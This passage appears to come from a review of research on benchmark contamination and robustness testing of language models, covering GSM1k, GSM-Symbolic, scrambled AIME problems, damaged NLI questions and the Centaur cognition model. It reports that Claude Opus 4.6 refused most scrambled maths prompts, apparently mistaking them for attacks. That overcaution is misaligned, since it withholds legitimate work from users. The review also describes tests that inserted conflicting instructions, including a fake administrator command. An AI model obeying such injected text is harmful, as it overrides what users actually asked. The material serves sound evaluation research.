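A tester can also replace the tests once developers have trained on them. Xing and colleagues showed that language models can write new templates with little human labour. The new templates need to differ from the old ones in more than wording, because BERT's gains on HateCheck carried over to related tests but not to new classes of tests.

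## School mathematics problems with changed names and numbers

Lewis and colleagues could search the training questions for repeats, but the training data of most large language models is private, so researchers have to infer contamination from the models' answers.

Researchers usually give the model new problems that it cannot have seen and that are as hard as those in the benchmark. A model that had recalled some of its benchmark answers should score lower on the new problems. Much of this research uses GSM8K, a collection of nearly 8,800 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its answer is a single number. The problems and their solutions are all online, so a model could easily have trained on them.

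### New problems matched to the old ones

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replacement for the GSM8K test set. For each new problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without using a language model, wrote one that took about as many steps to solve. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

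A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder. The researchers checked this in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- Two early models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets. This check is weak, because models that old can solve few problems of this kind.

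The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Each test has more than 1,200 problems, so the standard error of such a difference is a little under two points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft's Phi models and the models from the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored little or no lower on GSM1k, and some Claude models scored slightly higher.

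To test whether these drops were linked to memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports the view that some models had partly memorised the test. However, it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a model trained on many similar problems might also assign the text a high probability without having been trained on the test itself.

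A model can memorise part of a test and still be able to do the task. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems. A model whose score does not drop on new problems may also have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues think the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K problems from the training data of its largest model alone, so the strongest models may have seen GSM8K but can solve such problems anyway.

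### One hundred templates

Writing new problems by hand is slow. The Apple study *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, or 5,000 in all.

In one GSM8K problem, James sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he sends in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A template for this problem would replace "James", "3" and "2" with slots for a name, x and y, and compute the answer as x × y × 2 × 52. Each template has conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. The researchers read ten variants of each template and rechecked any variant that fewer than two models had solved.

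They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last column is for variants with an added clause that should not change the answer.

| Model | 100 original problems | 5,000 variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
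| Mathstral 7B | 80 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Some of the published figures look like copying errors. For instance, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B are both listed at 74.6% on the variants, although they are listed at 61% and 74% on the originals. The table above leaves out such pairs.

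Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a hint of contamination. They also claimed more broadly that current models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were instead copying solution steps seen in training.

Phi and Mistral models lost several points while GPT-4o lost almost none, which agrees with the GSM1k results. But the broader claim holds only if the drops are real and are caused by something other than harder arithmetic.

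### Drops within sampling error

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points. The drops of 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview are therefore small enough to be chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that nearly all the drops were statistically significant. They treated the variants as 50 sets of 100 problems and tested whether the average score differed from the score on the originals. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average over the 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the drop of 5.9 points is 12 standard errors. But this treats the original score of 88% as exact, although it also comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of 3.2 points. Allowing for this, the drop is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

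Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

The disagreement is partly about how much a good model's score should vary. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets differed by around 15 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues regard as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if the model had an 82% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on 50 sets would typically span about 17 points, so the spread is no wider than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a student who knows how to solve a problem should solve it whatever the names are, so the score should hardly vary at all. This is a fair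 point about reliability, since the model must be solving some problems in one version and failing them in another. But careless slips would have the same effect, so the spread is not evidence of memorisation.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a better test. Each variant comes from one of the original problems, so it makes sense to compare an original with its own variants. They reran 20 of the open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, and fitted this equation to each model's results:

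log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × v

Here a is a separate baseline for each template, v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and b measures the effect of being a variant. The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini. If no model had a real effect, about one in 20 would show a significant one by chance. Some models therefore did worse on the variants, but the evidence does not show that all of them did. The researchers did not retest the OpenAI models.

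### Harder arithmetic

If the numbers in the letter problem change from 3 and 2 to 7 and 4, the calculation becomes 7 × 4 × 2 × 52 = 2,912. The method is the same, but a model is more likely to miscalculate. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the Apple variants were generally larger than in the originals, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range "does not increase significantly".

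To measure the effect of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a score γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in it. The original letter problem has a γ of 0.78, and the version with 7 and 4 has 1.45. When they added γ to the equation for the eight models with significant drops, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of them.

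The researchers also asked the models to write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Larger numbers then made no significant difference, and Phi-2's drop was no longer significant. This suggests that Phi-2 could often work out what to calculate but got the calculation wrong. Larger numbers explained little of the drop for two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, and it disappeared when the worked examples used a different format. Długosz and colleagues attribute those drops to patterns learned in training, though the models may just have been sensitive to the format.

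Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection about arithmetic and checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Errors add up over several steps, so on a problem with four calculations this difference would lower accuracy by a little over two points. Gemma's total drop was about eight points, so arithmetic could account for perhaps a quarter of it.

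In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) later tried to remove this issue by keeping the new numbers small. Software changed the numbers in each problem and recomputed the answer. Accuracy on altered GSM8K problems fell by 12 to 26 percentage points for three open-weight models with 31 to 120 billion parameters. On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

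These drops are much larger than those in GSM1k, partly because the software altered only problems that a model had already solved. The changed versions could therefore reveal new mistakes but hardly any new successes. The software also produced the new answers. If it sometimes misread a long problem, its answer would be wrong and a correct model would appear to fail. Such errors would be less common with short problems, so the contrast between the datasets does not show whether the models or the software made the mistakes.

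GSM1k remains the better evidence of contamination because its answers are about the same size as GSM8K's and were checked by people other than the writers. Changing the numbers in an existing problem means a model can't rely on recalling the answer, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is memorisation or harder arithmetic.

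### Clauses that should make no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on school mathematics problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

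When the problems included an extra clause, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 22% and GPT-4o's from 95% to 63%. Larger numbers and sampling error cannot explain drops of this size. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause made no clear difference to its accuracy.

The problems may be flawed, since people rarely mention a fact in a maths problem unless it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation. Apple had not released its problems that contained added clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 of 945.

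On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models did in the Apple study. On the 117 accepted problems they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. Many of the rejected clauses were plainly unfair. In one, a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which should change the points total.

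But the filter may have removed difficult problems along with unfair ones, because a judge may call a clause ambiguous when it only misleads careless solvers. Claude Opus, used as the judge, kept 36% of the problems, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on that larger set, which makes the result more convincing. Still, some of the original errors were not reasonable readings. For example, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B should have counted the small kiwis, since their size doesn't affect how many there are.

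### Scrambled competition problems

By 2026 the best models solved nearly all GSM8K problems, so researchers moved to harder ones. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They changed only the way the text was written, in 13 ways, and nearly always told the model how to undo the change. Some examples are:

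- reversing the order of the words, or of the letters within each word
- mixing two problems together, word by word or letter by letter, and asking for the answer to one of them
- writing the text back and forth across a grid, or up and down its columns
- inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives

A person with pen and paper could undo all of these changes, and none of them alters the mathematics. The table shows the average drop in accuracy over the 13 changes for some of the eight models.

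| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Unlike the others, Claude's drop came from refusing to answer most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to trick the model. The refusals are a fault for anyone who wants an answer, but they are not evidence of whether Claude could have solved the problems.

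The open-weight models, whose scores fell by up to 54% on average, did well when words were changed but badly when the text was broken up. Qwen3 solved 16% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, and about 1% when it ran up and down. Gemini solved 99% and 65% in the same two layouts. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, so a change that splits every word leaves them with unfamiliar pieces. The low scores may therefore come from failing to recover the problem rather than failing to solve it. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past a length limit, and unscrambling a long text uses up much of that limit.

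In a separate experiment, each prompt contained several ordinary problems, and only the last was scored. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. Long working seems to interfere with later steps even when the model has nothing to decode.

The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are strong evidence that these models do not depend on the exact wording of a problem, but the drops do not rule out memorisation. Once a model has unscrambled an AIME problem, it has the original text and numbers, and the answer is unchanged. A model that had memorised the answer could then recall it. The Apple templates have other faults, but they prevent this by changing the numbers.

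### Typing errors and conflicting instructions

Even the strongest models in these studies have trouble with some ordinary changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a typing error in a tenth of the words in questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks. When the errors replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. In tests on smaller models, adding filler such as "um" and "you know" made little difference.

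GPT-5.4 could read words backwards but not misspelled ones, perhaps because the scrambled AIME problems came with instructions for recovering the text exactly, while a typing error may destroy information. A mistyped digit changes the problem, and Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers were the main cause of failure on GSM8K.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used a language model to write 4,473 variants of the same 100 problems that the Apple templates were based on. The variants fall into seven groups, each with five levels of severity. Automatic checks removed about a fifth of the variants, and Golsefid rejected any typing error that altered a number needed for the answer. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. In every row except the first, variants that changed more of the text have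 more weight.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and similar noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Rewording, noise and irrelevant sentences barely affected the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models did worse when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the problem. These ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. Not every such failure is clearly a mistake, because a model that follows the latest instruction may be treating it as what the user wants.

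The seventh group made the problem impossible to answer, and a model passed if it pointed this out. The models pointed out missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the calculation. Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time, although it was the weakest at arithmetic.

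The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which encouraged numerical answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models still identified missing information under the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers to these impossible problems, including its own, and Golsefid did not compare its marks with a person's. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results identify weaknesses worth testing for in newer models but do not show that newer models have them.

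### Reworded exam questions and disguised languages

Contamination is a greater concern for factual questions than for arithmetic, because a model can't work out a fact that it hasn't learned. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has been public for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. The paraphrased version changed only the wording. The indirect version also replaced names with descriptions, so the model being tested had to work out who or what the question was about.

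| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |

Llama and Qwen lost about 14 points on both versions, which fits the idea that they relied on familiar wording. But other causes are possible. GPT-4o wrote the new questions, and its score was the only one that did not fall on the indirect versions, so the wording may have suited it. The indirect versions also require an extra step. Chance could explain part of the drop too, since a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly five points.

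Some of the figures are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that the scoring program could not read its answers. The average loss on the indirect questions is 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 points in the results by subject, though both should describe the same answers.

Reddy and Karmakar also looked for memorised text more directly. They hid one of the wrong options in each of 513 questions and asked the models to supply it. The models reproduced it word for word in 14% of cases on average. This may be a sign of memorisation, because a question can have many possible wrong answers, although some options are easy to guess from the others. The study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence. It includes questions in which a model filled in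 a single missing word, which a language model can often do from the rest of the sentence.

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja and colleagues, 2025) disguises its questions more thoroughly. It uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. Experts systematically changed the spelling of each language so that the same reasoning still leads to the answer, but a model cannot easily recognise the language or use what it has read about it. Models scored lower on the disguised puzzles than on the originals.

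Unlike the scrambled AIME problems, these puzzles don't come with instructions for recovering the original, so having seen the original helps a model much less. The drop is therefore better evidence that the models had been using prior knowledge. It may still overstate how much they relied on that knowledge, because altered spellings also break words into unfamiliar pieces, as typing errors do.

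## Language models given damaged or missing questions

The scrambled competition problems and disguised languages still contained all the information needed to solve them. Testers can also remove information that the task depends on, as Niven and Kao did when they retrained BERT on warrants without their arguments. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave damaged questions to eight large language models without retraining them. The models kept much of their accuracy on MultiNLI, and the researchers tried to find out whether the models were recalling the original questions or using shortcuts that survived the damage.

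### Inference without nouns

The questions came from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MultiNLI, and from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. This invented example shows the main kinds of damage:

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | The dog chased the ball across the park. | No animal was outside. |
| Nouns removed | The chased the across the. | No was outside. |
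| Words shuffled | the park ball The across dog chased the | outside animal No was |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | dog chased ball park | animal was |
| Premise removed | | No animal was outside. |

The intact hypothesis contradicts the premise, but nobody could tell this from the premise without its nouns, "The chased the across the". If the task requires nouns, accuracy should therefore fall to about 33%, the rate for guessing among three labels. However, the damaged hypothesis still contains "No", one of the best signs of a contradiction in MultiNLI. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes that sign.

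Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

share kept = (damaged accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on intact MultiNLI examples, scored 87.8% on intact questions and 72.8% when the nouns were removed. It therefore kept 39.5 of its 54.5 percentage points above chance, or 72%. A copy fine-tuned on text without nouns scored 85.8% on intact questions, only 2 points lower than the model trained on intact text.

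The table gives the percentage kept. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds of questions, and RoBERTa's come from a larger version trained partly on ANLI.

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
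| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |

All the models except Grok kept far more of their performance on MultiNLI than on ANLI when the nouns were missing. The two sizes of Olmo 3 had the same training data and gave similar results, so size made little difference.

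MultiNLI's shortcuts are one explanation for the gap, and ANLI's subject matter may be another. ANLI's first two rounds use passages from Wikipedia, where names and figures often decide the answer. With numbers removed, the open-weight models kept at least 96% on MultiNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Nouns may also matter more in ANLI for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Removing verbs instead produced a much smaller gap between the benchmarks. GPT-4o, for example, kept 71% on MultiNLI and 64% on ANLI.

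Damage also biased the models towards one answer. When the nouns were removed from the MultiNLI questions, Muse Glimmer gave at least 96% of them the same label. Such a model's scores may still contain some information about the right answer, because its score for "contradicts" might rise on true contradictions without ever becoming the highest. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the model's average score for each label before choosing the highest. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have kept only 22% on MultiNLI instead of 49%.

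### The model that reasoned before answering

Grok 4.7 always reasons before it answers, while the other models answered directly. It was the only model to score higher on intact ANLI (77.9%) than on intact MultiNLI (71.8%), and it kept a similar share of its score on each when the nouns were removed. This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on MultiNLI's shortcuts.

The evidence is thin. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok on only 400 questions per task and could not correct for any bias towards one label, because Grok does not return scores for each label. Mistral Large 3, the only other large language model without this correction, had the next smallest gap. The researchers write that every system except Grok kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral kept 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI, a ratio of only about one and a half. Comparing one model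 with and without reasoning would be a better test, but Grok does not allow this.

### Recall or surviving shortcuts

If the models were recalling the benchmark, they should cope better with questions whose text was in their training data. Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers searched it for 13-word sequences from the test questions. They found 71% or 72% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% of MultiNLI's. Yet Olmo did much worse on damaged ANLI questions.

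They also compared two groups of questions, those whose premises they had found and those whose premises they had not, for each combination of four open-weight models, four sets of questions and five kinds of damage. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions.

This search is better at ruling out familiarity with the source text than familiarity with the benchmark. Wikipedia contains ANLI's premises but not its hypotheses or labels. The researchers found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses, too few for the same comparison. They searched Olmo 2's training data because no index for Olmo 3 was available yet. An exact search also misses reworded copies.

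Another of their checks shows how easily copying can look like memorisation in a contamination test. They hid one word in each question and asked Qwen3.8 to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, it was right 43% to 70% of the time, but in many cases it could copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the question, it was right only 23% to 35% of the time, and its accuracy on MultiNLI was not unusual.

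To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on MultiNLI hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and called a question easy if the classifier got it right. When nouns were removed, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy questions than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed words like "no" and "not", its accuracy fell more on the easy questions. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3.8 showed the same reversal, as we would expect if they relied on those words. The other five models did not show this pattern on MultiNLI. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 9.2 points more on the easy questions when nouns were removed.

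### New questions that no model had seen

The best evidence comes from 368 new NLI items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, neither of which took the test, wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples for one set and had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those where the labels agreed. That left 168 items in MultiNLI's style, 148 meant to avoid those cues and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

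The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept, in percent.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MultiNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
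| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models did better on the items in MultiNLI's style than on the cue-free items. The result was reversed for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left. Grok followed the same pattern as the other models, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning had stopped it from relying on shortcuts.

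Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models cope with damaged questions because of shortcuts in the benchmark, not memorisation. Their claim that memorisation isn't the cause is well supported. No model could have recalled the new items, yet the models did about as well on damaged versions of them as on damaged MultiNLI questions. Recall could still contribute to the MultiNLI scores of models like GPT-4o, whose training data is unpublished, but it isn't needed to explain those scores. A model could also have learned MultiNLI's cues from the benchmark's published training examples without recalling any test question.

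The first half is only partly supported. Without nouns, the models still kept 37% to 57% of their advantage on the cue-free items. The known cues therefore explain only the difference between the two sets, which ranges from 4 points for DeepSeek to 25 for Qwen. The rest may come from other shortcuts, such as word overlap, or from sound inferences based on the remaining words. The new items also contain stronger cues than MultiNLI, perhaps because language models repeat their writing patterns more consistently than people do. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the new items in MultiNLI's style and 54.3% on MultiNLI.

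The models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so their results on damaged or missing questions don't imply that they cannot do the task properly. A model may be able to draw an inference and still fall back on a shortcut when the question is damaged.

A model may also answer without the evidence because its training covered the subject. The researchers removed the supporting passages from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using biology learned in training. Using prior knowledge this way would be a fault in a test of reading, but it is useful in a system that answers medical questions.

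### Centaur without its instructions

Psychologists have argued over similar tests of Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Nature, 2025). Each transcript contains the instructions, followed by what the participant saw, which key they pressed and usually what happened next.

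The researchers scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood:

score = −ln(probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice)

On participants left out of training, Centaur had an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models and 0.58 for the original Llama (lower is better). These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice the participant made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

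Centaur makes each prediction after reading all of a participant's earlier choices, and people often repeat their choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could use patterns in past choices to beat specialised models even with no description of the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a paper in National Science Open, took this further. The two researchers, from Zhejiang University, chose the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. In one, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the points they win which trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

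- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output "J", whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the sequence of key presses.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and the original Llama on two, when it was given no instructions or the false order. It beat the specialised models on two tasks when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

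However, Centaur's predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original transcripts. Liu and Ding had also chosen the tasks where Centaur did best, so it could lose a lot of accuracy and still outperform the specialised models.

The false order is a poor test of understanding, because Centaur's developers trained it to predict what a participant will press, not to obey commands. If a transcript contains an order to press J and then shows someone repeatedly pressing I, a sensible observer would expect more presses of I. Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, because a careful reader could work out much of the gardening task from its record, which shows how many points each choice earned or would have earned.

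The test that leaves only the key presses is more convincing, because it removes all information about the task. But if people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, a model meant to predict those choices should use that tendency. Using it becomes a shortcut when researchers want to learn how people respond to the task itself.

### Which parts of the transcript matter

Four tasks are too few to establish how Centaur works in general. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same transcripts and damaged the prompts from 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

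share kept = (ln k − damaged score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for giving them all equal probability. The averages for eight models were:

| Prompt | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of what participants saw, and of the results, replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

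The last two prompts also included a minimal instruction listing the available keys. In the third, "a small white triangle" might become "a shape", but the layout of each trial stayed the same.

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But the models failed completely when they had the layout and past choices without the details. This is good evidence that they normally use what participants saw and were told. Xie and Zhu's result holds for two of the tasks they examined, but not for the average experiment.

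A model without useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero, so the strange prompts must have led them to confident wrong predictions. A model retrained on past choices alone might do much better, so the experiment shows what these particular models rely on, not how much past choices could reveal. It also did not test the original Centaur.

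Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions hardly changed in a task where participants repeatedly pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, and where the order carries no information. The predictions did change in a task where each offer of money depends on the participant's previous answer. A model that only continued a sequence of key presses would be unlikely to show this difference.

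### Choices that Centaur makes itself

A model can't copy a participant's habits if its transcript contains no human choices. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some experiments itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur behaved less like people on the same kind of task. People usually explore more when they have more turns left, and settle on the better machine as the turns run out. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. In another task, the better option became the worse one partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. A model can therefore match people's average winnings and predict their next choice well without choosing the way they do or being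 a good substitute for them.

New experiments are also a harder test than new participants in familiar experiments, for the same reason that a random split is an easy test. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models predicted held-out participants better than the best model without this fine-tuning, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

Centaur's developers have since tested it on more new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur's training improved its predictions on these tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The result supports their claim that Centaur learned something general, but a general habit, such as predicting that people will repeat rewarded choices, could also help on new tasks. They do not discuss Liu and Ding's altered instructions.

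### Tests of internal mechanisms

The debate over Centaur is partly about how it produces its predictions, and different processes can produce the same outputs. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation*, propose testing the process directly. A tester would write down rules that any sound method for the task must satisfy, then measure and change the model's internal activity to check whether the model satisfies them.

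One such test involves translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. The model reads a request and a schema, which lists the names in the database. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema has a table called "backup" with a column called "website", so the correct query is "SELECT website FROM backup". The names differ from the words in the request, so the model is supposed to look them up in the schema.

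The researchers trained two copies of a model with 33 million parameters, one with schemas and one without. The second copy could only learn which names usually go with which words. They tested both copies with and without schemas in the prompt:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
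| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The internal test used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. An example had to pass three rules in turn:

1. Changing the word must noticeably change how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the alternative.
2. The researchers run the altered prompt again, but at one layer they replace the internal activity at that word with a copy from the original run. This must restore at least 90% of the lost preference.
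3. The layer that restores the preference most often across all the examples must also work for this one.

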